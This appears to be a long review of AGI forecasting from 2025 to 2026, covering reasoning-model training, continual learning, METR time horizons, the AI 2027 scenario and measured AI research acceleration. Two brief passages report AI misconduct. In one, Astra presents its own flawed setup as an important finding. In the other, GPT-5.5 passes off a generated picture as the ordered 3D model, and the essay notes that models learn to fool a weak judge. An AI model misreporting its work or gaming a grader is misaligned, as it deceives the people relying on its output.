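Sarma and colleagues say the central disagreement in forecasting AGI is arguably whether scaling will lead to it. They split this into two questions, whether scaling will keep producing gains at the largest sizes and whether those gains will ever amount to general intelligence. LeCun and Sutton can agree that the gains will continue and still deny that they lead to AGI. Optimists point to scaling laws that have held over several orders of magnitude. Doubters point to failures on unfamiliar problems and to the limited supply of text. Companies will probably use up the good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Some doubters also argue that current systems cannot invent the methods that would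 replace them. If so, people would have to discover those methods, and forecasts that rely on AI to speed up AI research would predict AGI too early.

Sarma and colleagues think training runs costing $10 billion or more will supply the best evidence, if researchers test the resulting models on problems that are new to them. A change in how companies train models had already produced one large advance.

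### How companies made reasoning models

OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the recipe for its own, R1, so outsiders know fairly well how it works:

1. Start with a large language model that has already learned from text.
2. Give it a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a piece of code with tests.
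3. Have it write many separate attempts, each with its working.
4. Score an attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
5. Adjust the model's parameters so that the better attempts become more probable and the worse ones less.
6. Repeat with a great many problems.

This is reinforcement learning, Sutton's field. In its simplest form, the adjustment in step 5 is proportional to the sum over all attempts of (r − r̄) × ∇log p, where r is an attempt's score, r̄ is the average score for that problem, and ∇log p is the change in the parameters that would most increase the attempt's probability. If four of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem doesn't change the model.

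The starting model therefore has to be good enough to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right is under 2%, but if it succeeds once in ten tries, the chance is 81%. DeepSeek found that the method failed to improve its smaller models on competition mathematics but worked on its largest. During training without any human examples of reasoning, an early version of R1 improved from about 16% to over 70% on the AIME, a hard contest for American high-school students. Its attempts grew longer, and it began going back to check its steps, although nobody had programmed this.

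### Discovery or scaling?

There is a good case that reasoning models used only known parts. Ronald Williams published the basic rule for adjusting a network through reinforcement learning in 1992. By 2021 Google researchers were training models to write out intermediate steps, and in 2022 a team from Stanford and Google trained a model on its own successful reasoning. The network was still a transformer. OpenAI reported that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, much as earlier models had improved with more text. Training this way eases the shortage of text because the model's own attempts become the training data.

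Yet researchers had all these parts for at least two years without producing anything like o1. Many expected to need something more elaborate, such as grading every step of a solution or searching through a tree of possible steps as AlphaGo had done. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well. Researchers had not known that scoring the final answer was enough. Enlarging the old kind of model had also begun to bring smaller gains. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025, scored far below much smaller reasoning models on the AIME.

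If reasoning models were a discovery, the critics were right that enlarging text predictors would not be enough, and the AAAI respondents who said "unlikely" had just seen an example. But the discovery came quickly, from the companies that were doing the scaling, and a forecast that allowed a decade for it would have been far too long. If reasoning models were scaling, Amodei's side was right, and planning, which was on the critics' list, improved greatly without any new idea. The categories of Sarma and colleagues do not settle this, because reasoning models could be either the "improved training techniques" their optimists count on or the "new training paradigms" their doubters wait for.

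*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts advances into three sizes instead of asking only whether a breakthrough is needed. "Business-as-usual" research is incremental, a "standard breakthrough" is about as large as the step to reasoning models, and a "paradigm shift" is as large as the pretrained transformer. Forecasters can then debate how many advances of each size remain. Suppose standard breakthroughs come one after another, and the wait for each is exponentially distributed with a mean of three years. The chance of having AGI within five years is then 81% if it needs one more breakthrough and 23% if it needs three.

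In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes that add up, and fewer to breakthroughs like the transformer. But efficiency figures would miss a discovery that made something possible for the first time, a limitation that Christiano's chess comparison also showed. Genewein and colleagues also think the current approach could reach its limits by the end of the decade.

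### Predictions about what models could never do

The critics' record on specific claims is poor. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. He argued that this is obvious to anyone who sees it but that no text explains it. Within about a year, people were getting the right answer from the model behind ChatGPT, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered such questions easily. Either enough text implies the fact, or the model had combined other facts to reach it.

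LeCun can reply that describing a push in words is far from understanding one, and for a while good evidence supported this. Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, Meta's test of whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. Since then models have become much better at acting in physical settings. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its model Claude Fable 5.2 controls physical robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, the model beat most systems built specifically to control robots. A general model that can do this must represent something about how objects behave, though that is still weaker than the world model LeCun wants.

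In 2019 François Chollet created ARC-AGI to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar, an ability he thought scaling would not supply. In each puzzle, a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. For five years he looked right, as scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 to about 5% for GPT-4o. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. The third version of the test replaces the grids with small interactive games. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model of that name scored 99.9% on it. According to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Chollet was right that larger text predictors would fail and that a system able to pass would need something they lacked, but such systems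 arrived much sooner than the long plateau suggested.

Karpathy's remark about computer use also became outdated quickly. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, taking about 40 minutes per task. Karpathy's tone had already changed by June, when he called Fable 5 a step change, particularly in long sessions on difficult problems, according to the newsletter *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

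These cases overstate how often sceptics are wrong, since people remember refuted predictions and rarely collect those that held. But each case concerned something a model could get slightly better at during training, so a better model or a new kind of training could gradually reduce the difficulty. The claim that models do not learn lastingly from experience is different, because if a company freezes a model's parameters at release, a model of any size will forget what it learns in use. The only remedies are to store information outside the model or stop freezing it.

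### The 43 missing points

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, shows that gap by comparing AI with a well-educated adult in ten domains. The domains come from a standard theory of human intelligence, and each is worth ten points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
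| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage means keeping what one has learned from new experience, and retrieval means recalling stored knowledge accurately without making things up. GPT-5 missed 43 points, ten of them in storage, more than in any other domain.

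Khoja, a co-author of the paper, and Hiscott went through the gaps and judged that ordinary engineering would probably close nearly all of them. On part of a spatial reasoning test, the score rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. Models also scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when the puzzles were described in words, which suggests that they had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of questions on a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, so the problem looked solvable. For world modelling, Khoja and Hiscott offered little besides the hope that general progress would raise those scores too.

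Khoja and Hiscott thought storage was the exception because it needed a breakthrough, though probably only a standard one. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

The score's trend gives a similar date. It rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that pace it would gain the remaining 38 by about September 2028. But the agreement is weak evidence, because storage contributed nothing to the trend. A system with no lasting memory would score at most 90 even if it were perfect at everything else, so Khoja's 95% threshold makes continual learning a prerequisite. A definition based on paid work might not, if notes turned out to be good enough for most jobs.

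### Where continual learning stands

Whatever a user tells a language model goes into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and is lost when the session ends. After a year at a law firm, an employee knows its clients, its habits and the partners' preferences, but a model used there for a year starts every session without this knowledge unless someone supplies it.

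Companies mostly deal with this by having models save notes. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for example, has Astra keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next. Notes work well for facts and plans but less well for skills, because much of what people gain from practice is hard to write down. As the notes pile up, the model also has to find the right ones and reread them. Khoja and Hiscott call this use of a large context window to imitate lasting memory a "capability contortion" and think it is impractical over weeks or months.

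The more direct method is to keep training the model on what it experiences. But the same parameters serve every skill, so an update that teaches a model one firm's procedures can make it worse at French. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a model write its own study material from new information and train on it. The model learned new facts but remembered earlier ones less well as the updates accumulated. Later that year, Google researchers proposed a network in which some parameters change quickly and others slowly, so that the slow ones preserve older knowledge.

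Even a method that worked in the laboratory would be awkward to sell. Companies save money by serving many customers at once from a single copy of a model, and they would lose part of that saving if each customer's copy changed separately. The model in use six months after release would also differ from the one they had tested.

In August 2025 Amodei said that many ideas close to existing ones, such as updating a model's parameters while it works through its context, might provide continual learning. His Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas forecast that the problem would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. Amodei was more cautious in February 2026, when he told Patel that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two, and that it might not be a barrier at all, since a long enough context could hold weeks of experience.

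By early December 2026, as far as is publicly known, none of the leading companies was selling a general model that updates its own parameters from each customer's work. Douglas's forecast looks likely to fail on a strict reading, but it has largely come true on the looser reading that companies would find some way for agents to carry on with long projects. Companies also release new versions so often that the models keep learning in a sense. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, for example, appeared in autumn tests only weeks apart. But a new version learns only from what its developer chose to train it on, which does not include information about the law firm's clients.

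### Work that no program can check

When Astra launched in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Tests of paid work leave the question less settled. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's jobs, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and research planning, and people graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on the grading sheets.

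Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because a manager would send the work back. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, as the models may have got the easy items right. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer had made a simple one. But Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step.

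Three weeks later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks. In research the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

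The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale Labs collected real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and jewellery designs, with the files the original professionals delivered. An AI agent's score is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5 scored 57% on *A Definition of AGI* but less than 2% on this index.

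The best score was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 that November. The odds of success rose about sevenfold in the first eight months and nearly fourfold in the next five, which is close to 30% a month in both periods. At that rate an agent would match the professional on 90% of projects around September 2027. However, part of the early rise came from better test conditions, since newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, a larger budget and a second agent to criticise the draft. The remaining projects may also be harder for AI than those it can already do.

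The time a project took a human professional did not predict whether an agent would succeed at it. Agents finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at short jobs such as transcribing music or playtesting a game. A February 2026 analysis listed among Epoch AI's *Publications* found that the tasks in benchmarks that put a value on office work are too self-contained for success on them to indicate full automation.

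Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. The training method for reasoning models would produce such a gap, because it needs a score for every attempt, and a program can score a proof far more easily than an advertisement. The Remote Labor Index is evidence against the gap growing everywhere, since nobody can check its projects automatically and agents have improved at them very quickly. Epoch AI's research tasks fit the argument better.

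If models could judge open-ended work as well as a client can, companies could train models on it much as they do on mathematics. So far, models judge it badly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator instead of the 3D model the client had ordered. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting it.

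The same judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The ranking may matter more for training, because step 5 of the recipe depends on which attempts are better than average and would work even if the judge were too generous to all of them. But a model trained against a judge it can fool will learn to fool it, and the faked bathroom shows how. Companies can pay professionals to grade instead, as Scale Labs does for the index, but people are far slower and more expensive than a program that checks proofs.

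## 2025 to 2026: forecasts built as a chain of milestones in AI research

AGI may still need discoveries, such as a method for continual learning. The Median Group and Cotra calculated as though people would make all of them. I. J. Good had suggested an alternative in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and would be the last invention people needed to make. Since 2025, several prominent forecasters have turned this idea into a chain of dated milestones. They focus on the point at which AI can do AI research, because such a system could find whatever else was missing. On this view, the number of missing discoveries matters less than when AI starts to make them.

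Suppose three gaps remain between today's AI and AGI, and researchers working at today's pace would need four years to cross each, or 12 years in total. Now suppose AI gives no extra help with the first gap, but makes research three times as fast during the second and ten times as fast during the third. The total falls to 4 + 4/3 + 4/10, or about 5.7 years. If the forecaster has overlooked a fourth gap, which researchers cross at 30 times today's pace, it adds only about seven weeks. A delay in AI's help adds much more time. If the threefold speed-up doesn't come until the third gap, the original three gaps take 4 + 4 + 4/3, or about 9.3 years.

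In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, found two supposed limits of current methods especially plausible: those in continual learning and in learning from small amounts of data. But he doubted that AI needed either ability before it could dramatically speed up research, since models with large stores of files and frequent updates might manage without them. He expected the missing methods to follow soon after the speedup. If he is wrong about continual learning, people will have to find a method for it before the speedup can happen.

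### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of these forecasts start from a measure developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR finds it as follows:

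1. Collect software and research tasks, some lasting seconds and others many hours.
2. Have skilled people do them and record the time. Where nobody has done a task, estimate the time.
3. Have an AI agent attempt the tasks.
4. Fit a curve to the agent's chance of success at each length of task.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the curve is logistic, an S-shape that runs between 0 and 1. One way to write it is

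chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and the AI itself may finish much sooner.

The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a slope b of about 0.8, and the same curve gives GPT-5 a 23% chance of completing a ten-hour task. When the curve is this shallow, a model fails at many tasks shorter than its horizon and succeeds at some much longer ones.

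In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and revised its estimates. The new estimated horizons were about four minutes for GPT-4, two hours for OpenAI's o3, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, to over three and a half hours, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. By the new estimates, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

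The forecast depends on which of these rates continues. A working month is about 167 hours, five doublings beyond Opus 4.5's time horizon. AI would reach a one-month horizon in early 2027 at 89 days per doubling, or in the summer of 2028 at 196 days.

The measure also has too few tasks that are hard for the newest models. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks that METR put at eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a wide range of six to 98 hours because the model could do nearly everything in the set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher describes guessing in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, which looked too low within weeks.

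ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time as well as the horizons.

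*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presented a revised measurement with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

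### From a benchmark to superintelligence

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI surpasses people, together with the forecasts behind it. Its central milestone was the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a leading company's coding staff would be with 30 times as many coders, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast.

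Eli Lifland and colleagues dated this milestone in two ways. The simpler one extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder, then adjusted the date for AI's help with research. The other method, called "benchmarks and gaps", had these steps:

1. Extrapolate scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering, until AI matches the best human results.
2. List what would still separate such an AI from a superhuman coder. The list included longer tasks, larger bodies of code, work without ready-made feedback, several projects at once, specialised knowledge of AI development, and low enough cost.
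3. Estimate how many months each gap would take at the current pace.
4. Add these up, shortening the later ones as AI speeds up research.

The forecasters then added three more milestones to the chain. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any human researcher, and artificial superintelligence is far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would take without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up the work at the beginning and end of the step.

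The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming the speed-up grows by a constant percentage for each unit of work.

| Step | Time with human researchers only | Speed-up from AI | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
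| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

The scenario thus compresses 118 years of human research into less than a year, going from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence by the end of that year. This result depends almost entirely on how much AI speeds up research. If AI never made research more than five times as fast, the same work would take 24 years.

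### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models*. Part of it concerned the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland and colleagues had given a large share of the probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years.

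On such a curve, the starting point has little effect on the forecast date. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 20,000 hours, or ten working years. A model that starts at 15 minutes gets there in 37 months, and one that starts at 15 seconds gets there in 41, so a starting horizon 60 times shorter delays the forecast by only four months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the two models would need 73 and 100 months. titotal thought there was too little evidence for a curve with such a strong effect on the date.

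titotal also objected that the list of gaps had little data behind it. METR had measured progress on longer tasks, but for most of the other gaps the forecasters had to judge the number of months themselves. Their wide ranges partly acknowledged this, though a simulation that draws thousands of values from guessed ranges still produces only a guess.

Lifland and colleagues accepted several of the technical criticisms and corrected the model, but they still considered the superexponential curve a serious possibility. They argued that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. They also argued that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, if AGI is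 possible, but it does not show when. According to the AI Futures Project, choosing the superexponential curve moved the simpler model's date for a superhuman coder from September 2028 to January 2027.

For a while the data supported the critics. In August 2025, commenters on tdo's thread pointed out that the superexponential line implied a horizon of about four hours at 80% success by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was only 25 minutes.

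### The AI Futures Model

On 30 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these methods with a single model that simulates the pace of AI research in three stages.

- Automating coding: the model combines METR's trend with projections of computing power, staff and AI's own help, and ends at the Automated Coder.
- Automating research taste: this is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The stage ends at the superhuman AI researcher.
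- Self-improvement: AI does all the research, and progress continues towards superintelligence or slows down.

The forecasters first estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They guess the time horizon it would require and extend METR's trend to that point. Cotra had based the compute estimate for transformative AI on the human brain and evolution.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder, about five years later than the old superexponential one. The AI Futures Project attributed the change to these revisions:

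- About two years came from expecting less help from AI before it reaches the superhuman coder.
- About one year came from new estimates of how the time horizon grows.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and workforce.
- About one year came from counting experiments as an input to research, where the old model had counted only labour.

The first revision included an error the forecasters had not noticed. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the effort going into software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. But ideas become harder to find, so a permanent doubling of effort speeds up progress by less and less. The old model also had a bug in how it calculated AI's help in the years before the superhuman coder.

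The same change weakened the case for explosive acceleration at the end. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many more fit into the next 14. In the new model's median case, counting only improvements in research taste, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, so ten doublings with the same six-month start take 13 years. But the doublings sped up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they did so at least as fast as in AI 2027.

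Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. Lifland's model gave late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

### Measuring how much research AI does

Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They advise governments to reconsider longer timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the work AI leads may not be the most important.

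METR assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews with staff. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before.

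METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this estimate was uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Individual speedups do not translate into equal speedups for the company, and the staff had put little effort into their answers.

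METR also listed reasons its estimate might be wrong. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, so the acceleration could look larger than it is. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and continued automation could increase them again.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details would have helped competitors go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also noted METR's finding that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked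 out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the public version "is missing too much".

A small experiment avoids the problem of self-reports. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster, randomly assigning them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this pilot covers only one task, with an easily measured result, and it compares two AI models with each other, so it does not measure the total benefit of using AI.

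In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI examined its own research staff's work and estimated that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved coding the systems that run finished models.

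None of these figures shows that AI can come up with the ideas. The best evidence that it can comes from outside AI research. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem open for decades. According to Aaronson, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

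That method is a discovery by any ordinary standard. But a mathematician or a proof checker can test a proof without running an experiment, while testing an idea for a better way to train models may take weeks on thousands of chips.

### The forecasts of 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their timelines again during 2026. The table shows how their dates moved, but the dates are not all for the same milestone. A superhuman AI researcher is a later step than an Automated Coder.

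| Published | Milestone | Median or central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 (model), 2030 (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | By the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 (all the authors) |

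In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways to estimate what an Automated Coder requires, because nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue growth, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

The large change came after METR's investigation of Anthropic. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, its contribution is about 2^0.8, or 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had not expected such a large speed-up. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group, their model had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026, and it came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. On 10 November, assuming no deliberate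 slowdown, they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

They compared several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
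| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on the share of work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of AI's help | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods share a few sources, particularly data from Anthropic and the opinions of its staff. The earliest date also comes from a small, unusual fraction of the runs of a model that had just been badly wrong. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later. They had not worked out why the model had failed, and called their analysis of the causes highly preliminary.

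Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought some people were overreacting to a report that should not have surprised them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### Compute, experiments and judgement

The most common argument against an explosive speed-up is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If waiting for experiments takes up a third of a research project, and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 1/3 + (2/3)/10, or 0.4 of its former time, so it runs 2.5 times as fast. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would run only three times as fast. The 25-fold speed-up that AI 2027 assumed for a superhuman AI researcher would be possible only if waiting for experiments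 took up no more than 4% of the original time.

In the example with three four-year gaps, capping the speed-up at threefold would only raise the total from 5.7 years to 6.7. The cap matters far more on the way to superintelligence, where AI 2027 relied on speed-ups in the hundreds and thousands. Limited compute is therefore a stronger objection to a rapid jump beyond human ability than to an early date for AGI.

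Researchers can also partly work around the limit. Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to choose research that needs fewer experiments. METR, in the findings Mowshowitz quotes, saw no evidence that compute, data or a lack of algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident, because its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic also removed the detailed analysis.

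A company that can run only a limited number of experiments gains most from choosing them well, which is why research taste is so important in the AI Futures Model. The model's forecast for research taste conflicts with direct tests. In the typical run that Lifland and colleagues kept for their February 2027 date, AI matches the median researcher's taste by September 2026. Yet when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement and planning experiments among the weaknesses OpenAI found, and Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's research had similar results. METR's test used public models, so Anthropic's unreleased ones may do better, but no published evidence shows them choosing experiments as well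 as a typical researcher.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam makes a related objection to relying on METR's trend. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He also says the gap between those horizons and the forecasts is widening.

As a rough check, a curve of the kind METR uses can be fitted to OpenAI's success rates. It gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is less than half the horizon METR measured for Opus 4.5 almost a year earlier, so Naam is right about the level. But the horizon doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend.

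At 80% success, however, the same curves give a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported, but they agree with Naam's finding that the 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than the forecasts assumed. Agents became able to do many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A researcher who has to check every result can still benefit from such an agent, but a company could not replace its researchers with it.
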